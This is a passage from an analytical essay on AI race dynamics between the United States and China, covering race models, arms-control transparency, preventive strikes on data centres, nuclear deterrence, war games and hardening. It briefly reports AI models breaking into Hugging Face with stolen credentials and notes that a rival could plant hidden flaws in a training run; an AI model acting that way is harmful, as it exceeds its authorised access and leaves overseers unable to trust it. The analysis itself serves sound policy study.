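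*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies' statement did not settle matters for bitcoin holders because it left open whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and fell back by mid-afternoon.

A Chinese official reading the same announcements would have more serious questions, such as whether the United States could now read some of China's encrypted messages. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, but an intelligence agency might still be able to use them against selected targets. The official would also have no way of knowing whether Washington had used the months of secrecy to prepare defences or attacks. The announcements showed that American AI could find such weaknesses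 but revealed almost nothing about what the government intended to do with them.

The companies had good reason to withhold the details, because publishing them would help attackers before everyone had switched to newer encryption, which rests on different mathematics. The companies also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". If two companies could make such discoveries separately, a Chinese lab might too, and the United States might hear of it no sooner than China heard of the American discoveries.

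### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Kreps would respond to this kind of uncertainty with openness and a faster race, but some models of technology races suggest that openness can backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution competing teams would sacrifice to be first to build powerful AI.

In the model, each team has a fixed ability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score always wins, and the chance that its AI works safely equals the safety level it chose. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

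Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. It stays out of the way as long as

*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain full safety only if its lead is at least *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

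If each team knows only its own ability, the able ones stay careful because they expect to win anyway, and the weak ones cut corners. If no team knows even its own ability, all of them make the same choice. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of ability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
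| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When *μ* is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners, and secrecy is safer than openness. Under secrecy, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, because otherwise an able and careful team wins. If the teams can see each other's progress, a disaster is likely whenever they are close in ability, which happens more often. The exception, in the fourth row, is that openness is safer when enmity is lower and cutting corners helps a team a lot.

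Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but governments could hardly return to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to total ignorance, when nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies in 2026 have a much better idea of where they stand.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In their version a state that is behind may get lucky. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

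1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, state 1 wins 60 percent of the time if *m* is 2, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

The case against openness is weaker when luck matters a lot, because a state then gains little by cutting corners, even if it knows that its rival is close. Openness then helps on balance, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Secrecy is safer only when small leads are decisive. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch between openness and secrecy being safer comes when *m* is 6.

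They illustrate the theory with four races from the Cold War.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' abilities secret | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk |
| Rivals' abilities public | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk | Space race: high risk |

In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built faster. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four, and by 1965 they had over 1,000. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he made it a priority after Sputnik's launch. An American satellite test failed in December 1957, and another succeeded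 the next month.

Four cases are too few to test the theory, and each has other explanations. For example, many states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The missile case still shows how a secret can speed up an arms race when the state keeping it is weaker than its rival thinks.

Under the theory, a race could also become more dangerous as it nears its end. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states are likely to see a race as more decisive when they expect research to move quickly or are sure of the main technical facts. Steady trends such as METR's may make states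 see an AI race this way. If progress depended on a lucky breakthrough instead, a small lead would matter less.

States cannot attack their rivals in either model. The disaster in both is an accident caused by haste, so the results apply to the pressure to race but not to crisis stability. Both models also treat ability as fixed, whereas a government that learns it is behind can buy more chips or steal an AI model. A large gap in ability may therefore reduce the pressure to race less than the models predict.

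### Openness that shows an attacker where to aim

A state that opens its AI projects to inspection has to worry about what else the inspectors will learn. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to convince a rival that the state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. According to the Belfer Center's announcement for a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a rival might learn about the state's other capabilities and its targets.

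The strike calculation from the discussion of takeoff shows how a reassuring inspection can lead to an attack. Keep the losses from defeat (100) and from striking (30) the same, and suppose a government puts the chance that waiting ends in defeat, *s*, at 0.6 and the share of the danger a strike would remove, *r*, at 0.4. A strike would avert a loss of 24, which is less than 30, so the government holds back. Inspections then persuade it that the danger is smaller, and *s* falls to 0.4. But its inspectors have also seen how the site gets its power and where the company keeps its backups, which raises *r* to 0.8. A strike would now avert a loss of 32, so the government attacks even though it is less afraid. If the inspectors had learned less and *r* had risen only to 0.6, a strike would still have averted a loss of 24, and the government would have held back.

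Cold War states could more easily let rivals count their weapons without revealing where to strike them. A rival could count missile submarines in port without knowing where they would be at sea. Data centres don't move, so a rival that can count them also knows where to target them.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House collection, place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has visible facilities and few civilian uses. Military and civilian AI are often identical and run throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to look closely at many sites and would come across military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Anthropic's redactions show how strongly a company may object to the publication of such information, even by an evaluator from its own country.

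Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, according to an essay on AI verification in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. A race for superintelligence may lack that shared acceptance. If the winner might gain a lasting monopoly, each side has more to lose from a rival's cheating and will demand closer inspection, but its own secrets are also more valuable.

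In the same Perry World House collection, Mueller lists concealing AI facilities among the ways to make an attack fail and transparency among the ways to reassure a rival. These measures conflict, but a government could try to do both by publishing test results and total computing power while hiding its backups and the layout of its networks. Inspectors may be able to confirm the published figures without seeing the rest, but that depends on verification schemes that are still in development.

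### Visibility in slow and fast takeoffs

The effect of better visibility depends on what rivals see, and a rival usually has less to fear from a slow takeoff. The table gives the most likely effect in each case.

| What the rival sees better | Crisis stability, slow takeoff | Arms race stability, slow takeoff | Crisis stability, fast takeoff | Arms race stability, fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
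| Computing resources | Helps | Helps somewhat | Little help, more false alarms | Little effect |
| Current capability | Helps | Usually helps | Depends on how afraid it already is | Harms if the race is close |
| Peaceful intentions | Helps | Helps | Helps if believed | Helps if believed |
| An exposed project | Harms | Mixed | Harms most | Mixed |

If progress comes mainly from building more data centres, rivals can learn a good deal about who is ahead by counting them. Counting can also keep a government from racing against a build-up that exists only in its estimates, a mistake the United States made in the 1950s. A takeoff driven by software would change the balance without much new construction, and a rival that counted only data centres would miss it.

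Better information about a rival's AI capability makes a relaxed government more likely to attack and a frightened one less likely. Suppose a government attacks if it puts its chance of defeat above 75 percent, and that a clear view of its rival's labs would change its estimate to either 90 or 10 percent. A relaxed government that starts at 50 percent would not attack without that view, but with it would have a one-in-two chance of arriving at 90 percent and attacking. A frightened government that starts at 80 percent would attack without the view, but with it would have a one-in-eight chance of arriving at 10 percent and calling off the attack.

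Delaney's and Mazarr's accounts suggest that China's leaders are closer to the relaxed government. Showing them that American AI was about to improve itself rapidly could then cause the crisis that secrecy had postponed. In a slow takeoff, the same openness would more often show them that they had time. In the race models, too, openness about capability is most dangerous when rivals are close and small leads are decisive, which is more likely in a fast takeoff.

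Evidence of peaceful intentions helps at any takeoff speed, but it is less convincing in a fast takeoff because a sudden gain in power can change a government's ambitions, as Patell and Guest warn.

Rivals are tempted to attack a project they can see is vulnerable, however fast AI is advancing, and the temptation is strongest when they have little time left to act. MAIM's supporters would accept this risk because a leader that knows its project is vulnerable may slow down. The leader may also start hiding and hardening its data centres, so the effect on the arms race is mixed. Visible protection improves crisis stability more reliably, because rivals have less reason to attack a project they can see would survive.

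When a rival sees progress matters as much as how much it sees. In the earlier twelve-month example, a government that recognises the first clear signal at once has nine months to spare to check the signal and negotiate. If it learns the same facts eight months late, from a leak or a sudden announcement, it has one month to spare.

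## Whether a preventive strike would work, and whether leaders would order one

A government that spots a rival's breakthrough in time still has to judge how long an attack would delay the rival's AI programme, and whether the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Evidence about what leaders would then choose comes from past attacks on nuclear programmes, war games, and what American and Chinese leaders seem to believe about AI.

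### How much delay an attack could buy

In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Mueller lists the means an attacker might use: missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage (from explosive to barely detectable), assassination, threats and psychological warfare. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these against rivals' weapons programmes.

The length of the delay depends largely on how much computing power the victim can switch to training from other uses. Suppose a company trains its models on ten equal data centres and an attacker destroys seven. A training run that took three months would take ten on the remaining three, a delay of seven months. If the company had instead used five centres for training and five to serve customers, it could switch all three survivors to training, and a three-month run would take five months, a delay of only two. Computing power that serves customers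 can therefore act as a reserve after an attack, even if it wasn't built for that purpose, though the company would lose revenue by using it for training.

An attack also leaves most of the knowledge intact. Bombing a uranium plant destroys the machines that make bomb material, but a finished AI model is a set of files, and a copy stored in another data centre would survive. The researchers would also still know how they built it. An attack therefore does the most harm before the programme has produced the model the attacker fears, when the attacker is also least sure that the model is coming.

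Chips are harder to replace than models, because a new chip factory takes years to build and few companies can run one. If an attack destroyed much of the world's stock of advanced chips, each month of new production would make up a larger share of the remaining stock. Much of that production is in Taiwan, so a strike on data centres could worsen the confrontation over the island.

Cyberattacks alone have done limited damage so far. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that they have never disabled a whole society, even in the Ukraine war, where Russia had every reason to use all it had. It adds that an AI would have no reliable way past an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. Stuxnet crossed one but damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. AI companies are easier to reach than air-gapped systems because they serve customers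 online. AI systems have also become capable hackers. According to *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities. But breaking into a company's network is easier than doing damage that lasts for months and that the company cannot repair from its backups.

Mueller points out that a low chance of success discourages an attacker only if the attacker could lose a lot by trying. Suppose a government sees an 80 percent chance of a defeat that it counts as a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 80. Sabotage that cut this by 5 percent would save it 4, and would be worth trying if the expected losses from the sabotage itself were below 4. Missile strikes that cut it by half would save 40, but a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 1,000, would add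 an expected loss of 50. The most likely attacks are therefore small and deniable, and each would probably gain the attacker weeks or months.

A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller notes that such a state might gladly sacrifice its own AI sector to destroy its opponent's, which is worth more. Fear of a wider war, above all a nuclear one, is what mainly protects the leading state's data centres from a large attack.

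### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

That fear would disappear if AI allowed a state to destroy or block its rival's nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in the same collection that AI would not allow this. He points out that before 1945 a country usually had to defeat an army before it could devastate the cities behind it, and that nuclear weapons removed this requirement. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons.

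Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction. Each state bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, and the state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one. Faster economic growth or better drones would not change this. To escape the auction, a country would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

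As mentioned earlier, he points out that a first strike involves thousands of untested steps, so even a small chance of failure at each step matters. If an attack has 1,000 steps, each 99.9 percent reliable and independent of the rest, it succeeds 37 percent of the time. If each step is 99.99 percent reliable, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A leader would have no trustworthy way to tell which reliability figure applied. The defender can also add decoys and choose routes or hiding places by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Hackers might disable a rival's command network, but only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

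Assuming that the steps are independent could understate the attacker's chance of success, since a single advance in sensing might expose every submarine at once. It could also overstate that chance, since one false assumption by the attacker could ruin the whole plan.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys are cheap, and missiles are not the only way to deliver a bomb. American missile defences have already helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels underneath them. Fearon also mentions the June 2025 attack in which Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck its airfields. The attack supports his point about getting weapons past a great power's defences. But it might also encourage a state considering a conventional attack on data centres, because some of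 the aircraft hit were long-range bombers and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Fearon objects to arguments that give AI any imaginable power, which he calls "AGI Calvinball" after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the missiles, but a country facing one might have several worse problems than its missiles. The only rational policy would then be to immediately destroy every project that might build such an AI, including one's own government's. He instead asks what even a superintelligence could not do, and finds limits in physics, randomness and missing information. These limits do not depend much on how fast AI improves, so his argument is more robust than one that assumes a slow takeoff.

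He concludes that a planned first strike would remain unlikely even if AI improved its odds of success, but that mutual fear in a crisis could become more dangerous. In the earlier example of secure forces, a government attacks only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 95 percent. If AI lowered the expected loss from striking first from 95 to 70, that threshold would fall to 70 percent. A government that put the chance at 80 percent would then attack instead of waiting.

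States would also respond by rebuilding their deterrents, sometimes in risky ways. To guard against hackers, for example, they might program missiles before launch and cut off all later contact with them. Fearon sees one mild benefit in cyber intrusion, because if each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. But this would not calm the leaders Rendall and colleagues worried about, who do not know that their systems may be compromised and go to war expecting to win.

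### How retaliation could weaken

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, share most of Fearon's doubts. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, they nevertheless said that AI could most plausibly weaken retaliation by finding the weapons, cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or improving missile defences.

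Mobile land-based launchers look more exposed than submarines. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A truck carrying a missile can hide under netting or in a tunnel, but satellites pass overhead, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects far more images and signals than its analysts can examine. China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, so it is easy to get pictures for training an AI to recognise them. Software could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search.

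A rival might never notice that better software had made its launchers easier to find. Filling the oceans with sensors or building a huge missile shield takes years and leaves visible signs, but improving the software that analyzes data a country already collects leaves none, so the rival would not know to hide its launchers more carefully. Winter-Levy regards the speed of AI progress relative to the rival's adaptation as the critical question. If AI opens a weakness within six months and the rival needs three years to close it, the rival is exposed for two and a half years. A slow bureaucracy can therefore leave a country dangerously exposed even when AI improves gradually.

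The case is strongest when several methods work together. Fearon considers the first strike and the missile shield separately and requires each to be nearly perfect. Suppose a state has 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's arsenal. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30, and defences that stopped 80 percent of those would let 6 through, though neither figure is close to perfect. Those 6 could still kill millions of people, and if the strike destroyed only 90 percent and the defences stopped only 60 percent, 24 would arrive. The attacker could not find out beforehand which estimate was right.

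Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. To strike, the president would have to trust that claim enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that even in a fast takeoff, the military would still need to test equipment, rewrite its plans and rehearse them without alerting the target.

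A disarming strike is therefore improbable, at least against forces that have had time to adapt. For the contest over AI, the weaker state's confidence in its deterrent matters more. A state that trusts its deterrent need not fear that a rival's superintelligence will put it entirely at the rival's mercy, so it has much less reason to attack data centres. But if it expects AI to find its launchers in two years, it has reason to attack before then. Secure nuclear forces thus discourage strikes on AI projects both by easing the attacker's fears and by making the victim's retaliation more dangerous.

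### When the temptation is greatest

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework for judging when a state would attack to stop or preserve a shift in power caused by AGI. The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes from a later version of the paper in *Import AI 430*. In the table below, the middle column gives the conditions that favour an attack, and the last column applies them to the United States and China in late 2026.

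| Variable | An attack looks better when | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | It is large, fast and lasting | AI is improving fast, but its effect on military power is uncertain |
| Effectiveness of an attack | The programme depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centres are large and visible, but models are easy to copy |
| Cost of an attack | The victim is unlikely to escalate | Both countries have nuclear weapons |
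| Inevitability of conflict | The rival seems sure to fight or make extreme demands later | The rivalry is intense, but the two governments are talking |

In this analysis, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from getting there first. They would also have to believe that force could prevent the outcome without starting a general war. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up.

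Several beliefs have to coincide before a leader would attack, which is a reason to expect attacks to be rare. If the four variables were independent and each had an even chance of favouring an attack, all four would do so only about 6 percent of the time. In practice they are linked, because a leader who expects superintelligence to be decisive will probably also expect the rival to use it, and may accept a greater risk of escalation. Dispersing and duplicating data centres directly affects the second variable, so the analysis recommends it if AGI turns out to depend on enormous concentrations of computing power.

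After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, reached the same conclusion. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns a laggard attacking a leader and tends to neglect the danger that a leader will attack to preserve its monopoly.

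A monopolist has some advantages as an attacker. It has seen AGI work, so it does not have to guess whether the technology is possible, and it may have better weapons and defences. In the strike inequality from the discussion of takeoff, defeat was a loss of 100, and an attack that removed 40 percent of the danger but brought a loss of 30 made sense only if the chance of defeat was above 75 percent. If AGI let the attacker remove 70 percent of the danger with a loss of 20, the threshold would fall to about 29 percent. But a monopolist may also have less to lose. If a rival's success meant a return to parity, and a loss of 50 rather than 100, the threshold would rise to 57 percent.

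Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues summed up their wider view in the title of a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*: "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't". In his chapter, which cites the article, Mueller argues that for AI to cause a war, it would have to make leaders more interested in using force, and deterrence would then have to fail. His optimism rests largely on deterrence holding. A leader may fear a rival's AI intensely and still conclude that attacking a nuclear power would be worse.

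### What governments have done before

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. In a 2010 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

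The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests now conflict over Taiwan. The findings about past conflict and opposing interests therefore suggest that either country might attack the other, while the finding about autocracy mainly suggests an American attack on China. But almost none of the countries attacked in the past had nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles towards nuclear-armed Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona in 1991, but it was already losing a war. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack them.

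American leaders also passed up chances to strike the Soviet Union during their nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. According to *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum essay, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who favoured an early strike. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack. The early arsenal was also small, so leaders held back partly because they recognised the limits of what a strike could achieve.

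In 1963 the Kennedy administration explored whether Moscow would cooperate against China's nuclear programme, but Moscow showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the following month. These two decisions are evidence against the idea that governments automatically attack a rising rival, and the Soviet one is directly relevant to the monopoly scenario. But a nuclear monopoly did not get stronger by itself, whereas a government with superintelligence might think its advantage was growing every month. That belief could make it more patient or more confident of success.

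The strikes on Iran show that governments can be willing to attack the nuclear program of a country that has no bomb. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The United States could not settle how much time it had gained, even though it had taken part in the bombing and had some of the world's best surveillance. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran.

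An attack can also change the programme it is meant to stop. After Israel's 1981 raid, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, and some historians think the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. A government whose AI programme was attacked would have the same reasons to hide it, and might take it over from private companies and give it a wartime budget.

The record is therefore better evidence of whether leaders would order a strike than of whether one would work. Governments have attacked weaker countries over technology they feared, sometimes repeatedly. They have almost always refrained from attacking rivals that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and in 1964 the United States also refrained from attacking one that could not.

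### What war games add

War games let analysts watch people face a decision that has no precedent. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. In the exercise called Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, participants advised the US president, guided by a simulated National Security Adviser. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

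Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage gave more aggressive advice, even where it could endanger stability with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

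This split is more informative than an overall result would be, because it shows that participants with the same facts gave different advice depending on what they believed AGI would do. It also complicates the idea that fear of AI leads to conflict, since in this exercise fear of the rival made participants more aggressive but fear of the technology pushed them towards cooperation.

Six runs cannot show how often a government would order an attack. Even if none of the six groups had recommended one, the result would be statistically consistent with a true rate as high as 39 percent. A hundred runs without an attack would lower that limit to about 3 percent, but only for similar players in the same scenario. The participants in Two Moonshots advised an American president, so the exercise provides little evidence of how a Chinese leader would react. Its designers also gave them a clear report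 of a Chinese crash programme, and a real government might never receive one as clear.

Real decision-makers sometimes take part in tabletop exercises. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran one on AI-enabled cyber threats with members of two House committees, one responsible for homeland security and the other for competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Members of Congress can shape budgets and laws, but the president would decide on a strike. The sabotage exercises that Abecassis cites are also more useful for showing which options players choose than for measuring how much damage sabotage would do, because the designers have to decide the amount of damage themselves.

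Researchers have tried using language models to generate far more games than people have time to play. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with simulated players in a two-move crisis game. The two groups behaved alike on about half of the 21 possible actions. Models have improved greatly since then, but even if they imitated expert players better, it would still be unclear how closely those experts resemble a president under real pressure.

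### What the two leaderships believe

If people with the same facts give opposite advice, whether an attack happens could depend on what a few leaders believe. Mueller's point that expectations matter more than facts also applies to disarming strikes. Even if no country could carry one out, a government that feared one could still attack to prevent it.

American politicians have heard the case for an AI race for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies spread it through channels such as advertisements and white papers. At the start of President Trump's second term, Alexandr Wang told him in an advertisement that America must win "the AI War". Two months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that destabilising AI projects could raise the odds of a great-power war. An official who accepted both messages would believe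 that losing the race was intolerable and that a rival might use force to avoid losing.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS took this as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race, but the speech's theme does not necessarily imply that. A country can seek to lead on rules, exports and the use of AI without expecting superintelligence to give it control over its rivals, and most accounts of Chinese policy describe aims like these.

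By the autumn of 2026, Trump and Xi were at least treating advanced AI as a serious danger. *‘Looming dangers’ under China-US ties* (Cao, 2026) reported in June that the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison thought both governments recognised that some uses of AI could harm them both. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said in September that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists AI among the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House that month. After the visit, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence".

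When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

These meetings weaken the claim that policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They do not show that either leader expects superintelligence to give one country a decisive advantage, the belief that Burdette and Demelash found most dangerous. The concerns voiced in public have centred on dangers that both countries share, and in Two Moonshots such concerns were associated with a preference for cooperation. Leaders may, however, speak of shared dangers in public while planning for domination in private.

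Alarming leaders about superintelligence could provoke an attack, but keeping them ignorant seems irresponsible, as Clark notes. People who advise governments face this dilemma, as do MAIM's supporters. Fearon's argument offers a partial way out, because a leader can take superintelligence seriously and still believe that a secure nuclear force would protect the country from conquest. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private American company. That doubt would make American domination seem less likely to them, but an accident more likely.

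## Which measures help one kind of stability and harm the other

Governments can act before a crisis to change what a rival's leaders would choose during it. Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection groups the options into three approaches. A country can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation so that attacking would do the rival too much harm, or reassure the rival so that peace looks better than attacking.

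Each approach changes a different part of the strike condition from the discussion of takeoff, *s* × *r* × *V* > *C*. Protection lowers *r*, the share of the danger a strike would remove. Threats raise *C*, the expected cost of striking. Reassurance lowers *s*, the chance that waiting ends in defeat, or *V*, the loss from defeat.

Mueller warns that the approaches can undercut each other. A country cannot fully protect its AI projects and also leave them exposed as a sign of goodwill. Forces that can retaliate can also attack first, and technology shared to calm a rival may help the rival attack. He also counts destroying an enemy's offensive weapons as a form of protection, although that could start a major war. His framework deals only with averting attacks, not with how each measure affects the build-up.

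### Hardening and the months before it is finished

Burying data centres, spreading them out and guarding their software all lower *r*, the share of the danger that a strike would remove. Suppose a government puts its chance of defeat at 70 percent, with *V* at 100 and *C* at 30. If a strike would remove half of the danger, it averts an expected loss of 35, which is more than *C*, so it is worth ordering. If these measures cut *r* to a fifth, a strike averts only 14 and is no longer worth ordering.

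Hardening can have the opposite effect while it is under way. Suppose the same government expects to learn within six months whether the danger is real. Striking at once gains it 35 − 30, or 5. If it waits, there is a 70 percent chance that it learns the danger is real, in which case a strike gains 20. Waiting is therefore worth 14, so the government waits. Now suppose the leader will finish hardening in those six months. Even if the danger proved real, a later strike would avert only 20, less than the 30 the government would lose by striking. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the government strikes at once.

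A rival government may also suspect that the construction is cover for a rush to superintelligence. If it puts its chance of defeat at 50 percent, it does not attack, because a strike on the unfinished sites would avert a loss of only 25. If seeing tunnels and private power plants raises that estimate to 65 percent, a strike would avert a loss of 32.5, and the government attacks.

Supporters of MAIM have a further objection to hardening, because their regime depends on sabotage being likely to work. Suppose the leader gives up 30 units of value to attempt a dash and receives 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the dash, the expected return is 20, which is less than 30, so the leader does not try. If hardening lowers that chance to 30%, the expected return rises to 70 and the dash becomes worth attempting.

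Delaney says people who favour MAIM should stop short of "cybersecurity level 5", the top level on a RAND scale, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. Rivals could then see into each other's projects and disrupt them with software, which would make missile strikes less likely. By contrast, Delaney says people who favour an American lead should harden data centres in advance and invest in training models across several sites.

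A laboratory deliberately left open to Chinese hackers is probably open to Russian hackers and criminals too. Mueller adds that it would be hard to make the American AI sector vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because it is large, has a lot of duplication and belongs to many private firms.

But MAIM's supporters are right that partial protection can push an attacker towards more violent methods. If a company secures its software but leaves its buildings exposed, a rival that would have tried a cyberattack may consider missiles instead. Some attacks would get around most hardening. Delaney mentions nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics across the country. A rival could also plant hidden flaws in a training run, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models for military work.

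Careful timing makes the conflict easier to manage. Within weeks or months, a company can copy its models to other sites, stock spare parts and rehearse moving work between data centres. These steps give a rival little time to attack before they are complete, and cloud businesses need them anyway. Burying a data centre takes years, so a country should start while its rival is still fairly relaxed and explain what it is doing. A slow takeoff leaves time to finish, but in a fast one, a government that starts digging after the first clear signs of self-improvement gives its rival a deadline for attacking and may not finish before the takeoff is over.

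The case for hardening early is stronger than the case for staying exposed. Hardening removes a threat of attack that may not deter a dash for superintelligence anyway, and it protects against terrorists, criminals and panicked governments. It may slow the build-up by taking money from research, but a rival may mistake backup capacity for an attempt to pull ahead, and dispersed chips are harder to count if the two countries ever agree on a limit.

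### Hiding sites and choosing where to build

Hiding a data centre can protect it from attack without hardening it. But concealment is worse than hardening for arms race stability, because a rival that suspects hidden sites will assume there are many. If American analysts can see ten Chinese data centres and think there might be anywhere from none to ten more, a cautious government will plan against twenty. Discovery of a secret site would also make a crisis worse, because the site would look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence, whatever its purpose. These dangers are greatest in a fast takeoff, when a rival that discovers a site late has little time to check what it has found. A country does better to declare its sites and hide only details such as where it keeps its backups.

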